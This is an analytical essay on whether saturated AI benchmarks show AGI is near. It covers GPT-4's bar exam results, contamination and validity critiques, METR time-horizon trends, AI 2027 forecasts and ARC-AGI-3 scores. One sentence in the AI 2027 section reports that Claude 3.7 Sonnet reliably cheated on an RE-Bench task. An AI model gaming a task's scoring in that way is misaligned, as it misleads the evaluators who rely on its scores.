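# The argument that saturating benchmarks shows AGI is imminent

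## What the argument claims, and its first test on human exams in 2023

According to the argument from benchmark saturation, artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be near because AI systems now reach the top of each new test soon after researchers write it. An early version drew wide attention in March 2023, when OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of candidates on a simulated US bar exam. The tests have become much harder since then, and people still disagree about what a high score proves.

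A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, became saturated in September 2026 under one way of running the test. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the games, reported results for OpenAI's model at six settings of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. With a plainer set-up that let it keep only its own notes, the scores ranged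 from 17.5% to 62.7%, which still separated the settings clearly.

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, including, for example, the desk work of lawyers and engineers. OpenAI has described it instead as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, requires that a system efficiently learn skills its training data did not cover. Helen Toner, who collected these and several other definitions, points out that AI is much better at some tasks than others, so a system may meet one definition long before it meets another.

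Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A written driving test has high construct validity for knowledge of road signs but low validity for parking. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If that data included a web page with a puzzle and its solution, the model may reproduce the solution and still fail on the next puzzle.

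### The argument step by step

Laid out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. AI systems reach the ceiling of each new test faster than they reached the last.
2. The tests measure general ability.
3. The trend will continue.
4. So AI with general ability at the human level is near.

Step 1 is fairly well supported. Simon Willison (2024) quotes Chollet on the first ARC test, where the best scores took four years to rise from 0% to 5%. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 system scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing. Progress on the third test was faster. ARC Prize announced the test on 25 March 2026, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two leading models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% by 1 May. GPT-6 Astra's results came four months later. One family of puzzles doesn't establish a general acceleration, but the pattern is familiar enough that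 Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as being "created and solved with clockwork regularity".

Step 3 is hard to pin down because a test score can't be extrapolated past 100%. A system that only just masters the test gets the same mark as one that could master a far harder test. The pattern in step 1 can continue, with people writing harder tests and AI mastering those too. But that pattern can indicate how close AGI is only if the tests measure progress toward AGI, which is what step 2 asserts.

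Without step 2, steps 1 and 3 support only the prediction that AI will keep mastering the kinds of test that people know how to write. ARC Prize itself rejects the strong form of step 2. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation warned that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It maintained this position after Astra's result, arguing that the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

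Step 2 is more plausible if weakened to the claim that some tests carry some information about general ability. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch. Astra, at its highest effort setting and with its hidden reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The games were built to be unfamiliar, so this result is better evidence of an ability to learn than a high mark on a vocabulary quiz. But the weaker claim gives no date for AGI, because it leaves open how much of general ability the test misses.

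### Who has argued from test scores

Public statements usually contain only part of the argument. The day after GPT-4's release, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) presented the result as proof that an AI program "can perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". This applies step 2 to a single profession, inferring directly from an exam result that the program can do the job.

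Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, came closer to making the whole argument at a Stanford forum in March 2024. He invited his audience to imagine a list of every possible test and said, "I'm guessing in five years we'll do well on every single one." BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia CEO backs computers to think like humans in five years* (2024) reports that he expected AGI soon if the word meant passing human tests, but said it might be much further off by other definitions. Huang thus made step 2 true by definition, which is legitimate, but his forecast then covers only performance on tests.

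OpenAI promoted benchmark scores and talked about AGI when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with the words quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But in remarks reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and did not base his belief on the scores. Mike Knoop, another co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

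Two other groups make different arguments that are easy to confuse with this one. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had arrived, but their reason, as reported by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The forecasters who in 2025 extended benchmark trends to predict a date put further steps between a saturated test and AGI, so an objection to the simple version of the argument may not apply to their forecasts.

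### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI gave GPT-4 many exams written for people. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states accept in some form, the model scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, about the 10th percentile. In the same abstract that announced the result, OpenAI called GPT-4 "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", but this caveat got less attention than the percentile.

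The other scores on the list already cast doubt on step 2. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, but at about the 54th on the writing part. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, and below the 5th on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. If these tests all measured the same general ability, a model should score at roughly the same percentile on each of them.

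The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised two objections in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. The first was possible contamination, meaning that test problems may have been in GPT-4's training data. That data ended in September 2021, and the programmer Horace He had noticed that the model solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones dated before 5 September and failed every one dated after 12 September. Given only the title of an old problem, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access. Ten problems from each period is a small sample, but such a sharp drop at the cutoff is hard to explain without some memorization.

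OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each exam question. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method brittle because it would miss a copy of the question with the names and numbers changed.

The contamination objection was never strong for the bar exam score, the most famous result of the episode, and it has more force against most of the other exams on the list. OpenAI's own check found no overlap between the bar exam and the training data, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that OpenAI's collaborators had probably run a fresh exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes, however, that outsiders cannot confirm the data was clean.

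Their other objection, about construct validity, does apply to the bar exam. A lawyer's job does not consist of answering bar exam questions. The exam works reasonably well for people because they need reasoning skills to pass and then use those skills at work. A language model's training data contains something close to almost any question, so the model can get by with shallower reasoning. Professional exams also overweight subject knowledge, which is a strength of language models. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity for machines.

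They allow that shallow reasoning may be enough for some real tasks. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust inferences from exam scores to job performance, but it doesn't include an estimate of how misleading the scores are. To find out, they propose studying professionals who use AI tools in real work.

Eric Martínez went back to the percentile itself in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. The likeliest origin was a chart from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, on which a score of 300 sat at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they make a weak comparison group. Martínez used a July chart instead. Then, for first-time candidates, he assumed a normal distribution of scores around their mean of 287.6 and worked out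 its spread from the pass rate in New York. For a comparison with qualified lawyers he dropped everyone below 270, the usual pass mark. The same GPT-4 answers look quite different from one group to the next:

| Comparison group | Whole exam (percentile) | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| July candidates | about 68 | about 86 | about 48 |
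| First-time candidates | about 62 | about 79 | about 42 |
| Candidates who passed | about 48 | about 69 | about 15 |

(For the last group Martínez gives 48 in his abstract and 45 in his results. The lower figure fits his other numbers better.)

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part and got almost exactly the accuracy first reported, 75.6% against 75.7%. He trusted the essay marks less because the graders had no official rubric or training in bar exam grading. GPT-4's score of 298 is still a pass, 28 points above the usual passing mark, and he calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive. The bottom row matters most for step 2. Compared with people who had passed, GPT-4 did well on multiple choice but poorly on essays, which more closely resemble a lawyer's work.

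### Fresh contests

Results on newly written problems have made it much less plausible than it was in 2023 that high scores are largely a matter of memory. GPT-4 had failed ten out of ten easy problems when they were new. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* explains that the system combined several general-purpose models, none of which OpenAI had trained specifically for the contest. GPT-5 supplied the answers to 11 problems. An experimental model selected which answers to submit and solved the hardest problem itself, on the ninth attempt. According to OpenAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise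 AI*, the system had the same five hours as the students, and the local judges marked its submissions alongside theirs.

Mathematics followed the same course. Richard Chen reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), scored full marks. The companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and seven of the 666 contestants also scored full marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

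The answers to these particular problems could not have been in the training data, so contamination no longer works as a general explanation of high scores, though similar older problems in the data may still have helped. Construct validity remains in question because contest problems are short and self-contained, with answers that judges can mark within hours. A perfect score does not show whether success on such problems carries over to longer and vaguer work, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor asked about lawyers.

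### The exchange in *Nature*

In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego defended step 2 directly in a *Nature* comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". They don't need a trend or step 3, because they hold that AGI has already arrived.

Their case, as Erika Johnson of the university describes it, starts by arguing that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind or superhuman ability, since no individual person would qualify on those terms. They then set out three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation at the level of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text alone; in a 2025 study the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal olympiad results,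 PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They place current language models in the first two tiers, and add that few humans reach the third. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

The strength of this argument is its even-handedness. People infer one another's intelligence from what they say and do, and the four authors ask them to judge machines the same way.

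Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Marcus's newsletter. In the longer version, they object that the comment redefines AGI. They prefer an older meaning, which they trace to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, that AGI is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. The disagreement is therefore partly about what AGI means, much as Toner would predict.

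The three authors argue that very different processes can produce the same output. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often withheld judgment while the models tended to answer confidently. A model can therefore match people's answers on a test and still differ from them in a way that would matter at work.

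Some of their other evidence is out of date. They rely on 2023 estimates of how few workplace tasks AI could reliably do, which describe systems of GPT-4's generation. They also discount AI's proofs of open problems in mathematics as fast recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open mainly because they were obscure. By September 2026, OpenAI was crediting Astra with help on open problems that mathematicians had long worked on. Open problems have no answer key and are part of mathematicians' actual work, so progress on them is more direct evidence of mathematical ability than any saturated benchmark.

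Chen and his co-authors can still reply that nobody inspects a human candidate's inner workings before calling her intelligent. That is true, but we have long experience of how people who do well on an exam perform in the work that follows. Somebody still has to collect that experience for a new AI system.

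## 2025: forecasts that extend benchmark trends to a date

Saturated benchmarks alone cannot show when AGI will arrive. In 2025 several forecasters tried to estimate a date by choosing a measure that can keep rising, fitting a trend to it, and calculating when the trend would cross a chosen threshold.

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that people should take seriously the prospect of AGI by 2030, meaning roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work. He started from four causes of progress: bigger models, training that rewards correct reasoning, more time to think about each problem, and software that lets a model use tools over many steps. He expected all four to continue until at least 2028.

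To estimate how capable the resulting systems would be, Todd extended the results of ten benchmarks to the end of 2026. Half were projected to saturate, so they can't be used to date later progress. One measure, the length of software task that AI could do, had no maximum. It had risen from about a minute in 2022 to 30 minutes in 2024, and on the same trend it would reach six hours by the end of 2026 and several weeks by the end of 2028.

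Todd granted that AI might become superhuman at well-defined tests and stay poor at vague work that depends on a lot of context, since developers can't easily train AI on work that has no quick check. And if coding is half of a software engineer's job, making it ten times faster only about doubles her output. He did not infer AGI from saturation, and his main answer to these objections was the trend in task length. He also expected investment to hit limits around 2030, so that AI would either reach AGI by about then or slow down considerably. Much of his case therefore depends on one chart and its definition of task length.

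### How the time horizon works

The chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

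The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no such times and estimated the length themselves.

Next, each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. To these results Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom. An equivalent way to write it is:

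p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and an AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

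These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended, and AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

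The last step is to plot each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The best-fitting straight line through the points shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### From one hour to one working month

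Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, about 167 hours, as their finish line, partly because a new employee starts to be useful after about that long. Getting there from one hour means multiplying the horizon by 167, which takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling that is about 52 months, and at four months it is about 30. Other finish lines give other answers:

| Finish line | Doublings from one hour | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
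|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 37 months | 21 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 52 months | 30 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 77 months | 44 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 14.3 | 100 months | 57 months |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. From that starting point, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in August 2027 at the faster rate. At the slower rate, it would do so in mid-2029, which is also Kwa and colleagues' central estimate.

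The choice of rate depends on how much history one counts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Recent data are more relevant if something about AI training has changed permanently, but they cover fewer models.

The target is at least as debatable. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at the slower rate. The date also depends on whose working month is the standard. On a sample of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Matching the staff could therefore take another two to four doublings, though familiarity probably matters less on a month-long job, where a newcomer has time to learn the code.

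Errors in the horizons themselves affect the forecasts less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong too.

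Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which probably explains some of the speed-up in those years.

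Kwa and colleagues distinguish a one-month horizon on software tasks from AGI. Their tasks have automatic scoring and rarely involve other people, and AI did worse on the "messier" ones. However, its performance on those improved at a similar rate to its performance on the less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau.

### AI 2027's two methods

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates the programming side of AI research in 2027 and progress then speeds up sharply. *Timelines Forecast*, by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) with forecasters from the company FutureSearch, supplied the dates by forecasting when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder. A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best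 engineer. The definition leaves out deciding which experiments to run, and is much narrower than AGI. In the scenario, superhuman coders lead to AGI by speeding up AI research.

Their first method, time-horizon extension, extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, using a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. If the doubling time stayed constant, reaching Lifland's estimate would take 16.3 doublings, or roughly 73 months, and reaching Jurkovic's would take about ten, or roughly 45 months.

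But both gave substantial weight (45% and 40%) to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland's 16.3 doublings then fit into 37 months and Jurkovic's ten into 29. Any number of doublings would fit into 45 months, because the doubling times (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645, and so on) never add up to more than that. Once a forecaster assumes such acceleration, even an enormous disagreement about the required task length has little effect on the date. METR's faster recent trend gave the assumption some support, as did the idea that a two-month project is not much harder than a one-month project, but neither comes close to establishing it.

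The full simulation also accounted for AI speeding up its own development, the time needed to make the coder cheap and fast, and companies having better models than they release. Both men's median forecast was 2027.

The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, estimates when a benchmark will saturate and then adds time for each ability the benchmark leaves out. It uses RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. On those five, the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, while the best AI scored about 0.6 when allowed to keep its top score from several attempts. They set saturation at 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human attempts. A logistic curve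 fitted to past record scores reached that level during 2026.

They then estimated how long AI would need to close each gap. The figures are medians, in months of progress at the pace of 2024:

| Gap | What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
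| Feedback loops | No tests, only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times the workers at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. These sums indicate only the rough scale, because the simulation draws from a range for each gap. The calendar time is shorter because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research along the way. This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside both models, such as politics and the economy, they settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033. Lifland's and FutureSearch's 80% intervals ran past 2050.

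Much of the spread between forecasts comes from how they treat feedback loops. FutureSearch's forecasters noted that AI agents called RE-Bench's scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Most real projects have no such function. Jurkovic expected that AI able to handle very long projects would already have closed about half of the gap between tasks with and without this feedback, and his median estimate for closing the rest was three months.

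A list of gaps may miss some that become noticeable only after AI closes the others. The forecasters allow for these unknown unknowns in the bottom row, with 80% intervals that reach 30 months for Lifland and 59 for FutureSearch. Lifland made a similar allowance in the first method. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real work, but raised it to ten years on METR's tasks, largely to cover what those tasks leave out.

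The allowance answers the charge that they forgot about new gaps, but its size is a guess. Lifland's own comments suggest it might be too small. He wrote that he and others had repeatedly been surprised by progress on easily graded tasks but had seen less real-world effect than they would have expected. A disclaimer from December 2025 says that the whole forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

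The results also depended on how the forecasters modelled research. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland changed the model, mainly to better account for diminishing returns to research. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the second. In December the forecasters disclosed a programming error that had made the second method's median about nine months too early.

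### The time horizon nears its own ceiling

A time horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. METR finds the 50% point by fitting a logistic curve, which requires both tasks that an AI usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that AIs usually failed.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Changing the tasks also shortened the measured doubling time for models since 2023, from 165 days to 131. Over the 7.4 doublings from an hour to a month, that moves the forecast date about eight months earlier, with no change in the AI systems.

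A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". This made the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 hard to measure. The first estimate was 14.5 hours, with an interval that stretched up to 98 hours, as the newsletter Natural20 reported. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March, and two days later Ajeya Cotra, who works there, gave the figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, didn't take the exact number literally, but still concluded that her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, was much too conservative. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

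*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November 2026 and used much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A working month is about two more doublings, so if the trend holds, AI should be able to finish month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, about two years earlier than the central estimate from 2025. However, the human times behind the new figures are mostly estimates, so the length of task AI can finish is less certain than it was when the tasks were short.

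METR also added a few tasks that require judgment and are not scored automatically. One was to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing evaluations: METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. Part of this shortfall is what *AI 2027* calls the feedback-loops gap. Choosing what is worth researching is not one of the skills that define its superhuman coder, so a forecast of AGI needs to allow extra time for it.

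Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the extra time is large. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. If so, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly, at a rate nobody can infer from METR's chart.

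## 2025 and 2026: why a saturated benchmark can overstate or understate what AI can do

When the research organization Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

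In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. They distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically, but in stagnation the scores are not yet near the highest that seems attainable, so better models may spread them out again.

To measure saturation, they compare the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅:

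S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce on a test with a limited number of questions. S is 1 when the top five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, S was at least 0.7, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

AI has not necessarily mastered those 29 tests. The index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so the researchers acknowledge that a test can count as saturated whether the top five models are bunched at 10% or at 95%. The count also depends on their decision to replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate. For a 400-question test with top scores between 93% and 95%, this gives an S of 0.93, in the highest of their five bands. Using all 400 questions lowers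 S to 0.24, in the second-lowest band. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band when the researchers switched to full question counts, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little.

If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks with hidden questions should last longer. Akhtar and colleagues did not find that they do, but only four of their 60 benchmarks had hidden test sets, too few to settle the matter. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of similar age, though the groups still differ enough in age to make the comparison unreliable. Many benchmarks saturate quickly. Of those less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

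### Tasks that a computer can grade

As the same researchers point out, saturating a valid test is good news because it means AI can do the task. People disagree about how much other work that task represents. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, whose 17 authors include Kapoor, Kirgis, Narayanan and Toner, gives two reasons to expect less of AI than the scores suggest.

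Their first reason is that if a company can test a model on a kind of task, it can also train the model on that kind of task. To turn a task into a benchmark, somebody has to specify it precisely and write a program that checks the result. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, needs the same two things. Some software platforms, such as Harbor, support both testing and training. Even if the test questions stay secret, the model may have been trained on thousands of similar ones, which would explain why hiding the questions does little to delay saturation.

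A model that has practised on thousands of bugs is better at fixing bugs, so this practice isn't cheating and doesn't make the score false. But the score can't show how well the model will do on work that no program can grade.

The second reason is that benchmarks leave out most of the mess of real work, such as vague instructions and websites that behave unexpectedly. SWE-bench gives a model real bugs from open-source software and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. Kapoor and colleagues report that the projects' maintainers would reject many of the passing fixes. Some rejected fixes might need only small changes, but a maintainer still has to read them and find the problem. Several of the same researchers also found that AI agents' average accuracy had risen much faster than their reliability, which matters because an employer who can't predict which attempts will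 fail has to check all of them.

### What happened on successor tests

If a high score reflects a general ability, much of it should carry over to a new test of the same ability. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul compared scores on two benchmarks with scores on their successors. The score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to 0.37% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. However, the ranking of models held on SWE-bench Pro, and it barely changed when models answered 264,761 reworded versions of old questions. Paul concludes that a benchmark can show which model is better without showing how capable either one is.

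The SWE-bench drop is weak evidence for this, since lower scores are expected on a harder test. The ARC-AGI-3 drop is more striking because people can solve all the games without instructions. But part of that drop comes from a change in scoring. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on how many actions a player needs, while ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are marked only right or wrong.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game when the settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the official set-up.

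Scores have since risen greatly under both set-ups. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the September figures come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |
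| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The fall to 0.37% was real but temporary, and it counts against the idea that mastering ARC-AGI-2 had shown a general ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus accepts that Astra's result is impressive but suspects that the model will still have many problems with open-ended work in the real world, which the ARC scores can't confirm or rule out.

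Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That model is smaller than any version of GPT-2. The winner of the previous year's contest scored 24.03%, though on a different, private set of puzzles. If a model this small can solve a third of the puzzles, a moderate score on them doesn't require much general intelligence.

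### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most benchmark designers try to keep ahead of AI by writing harder questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at Google, instead tests how consistently models answer easy ones. It has 544 questions, in families of four close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

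The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The same arithmetic applies at work, where a 50-step job with 97% accuracy per step would succeed about 22% of the time if nobody, including the model, caught any mistakes.

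The researchers deliberately looked for weak spots, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. These figures therefore don't give the error rate on easy questions in general. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions.

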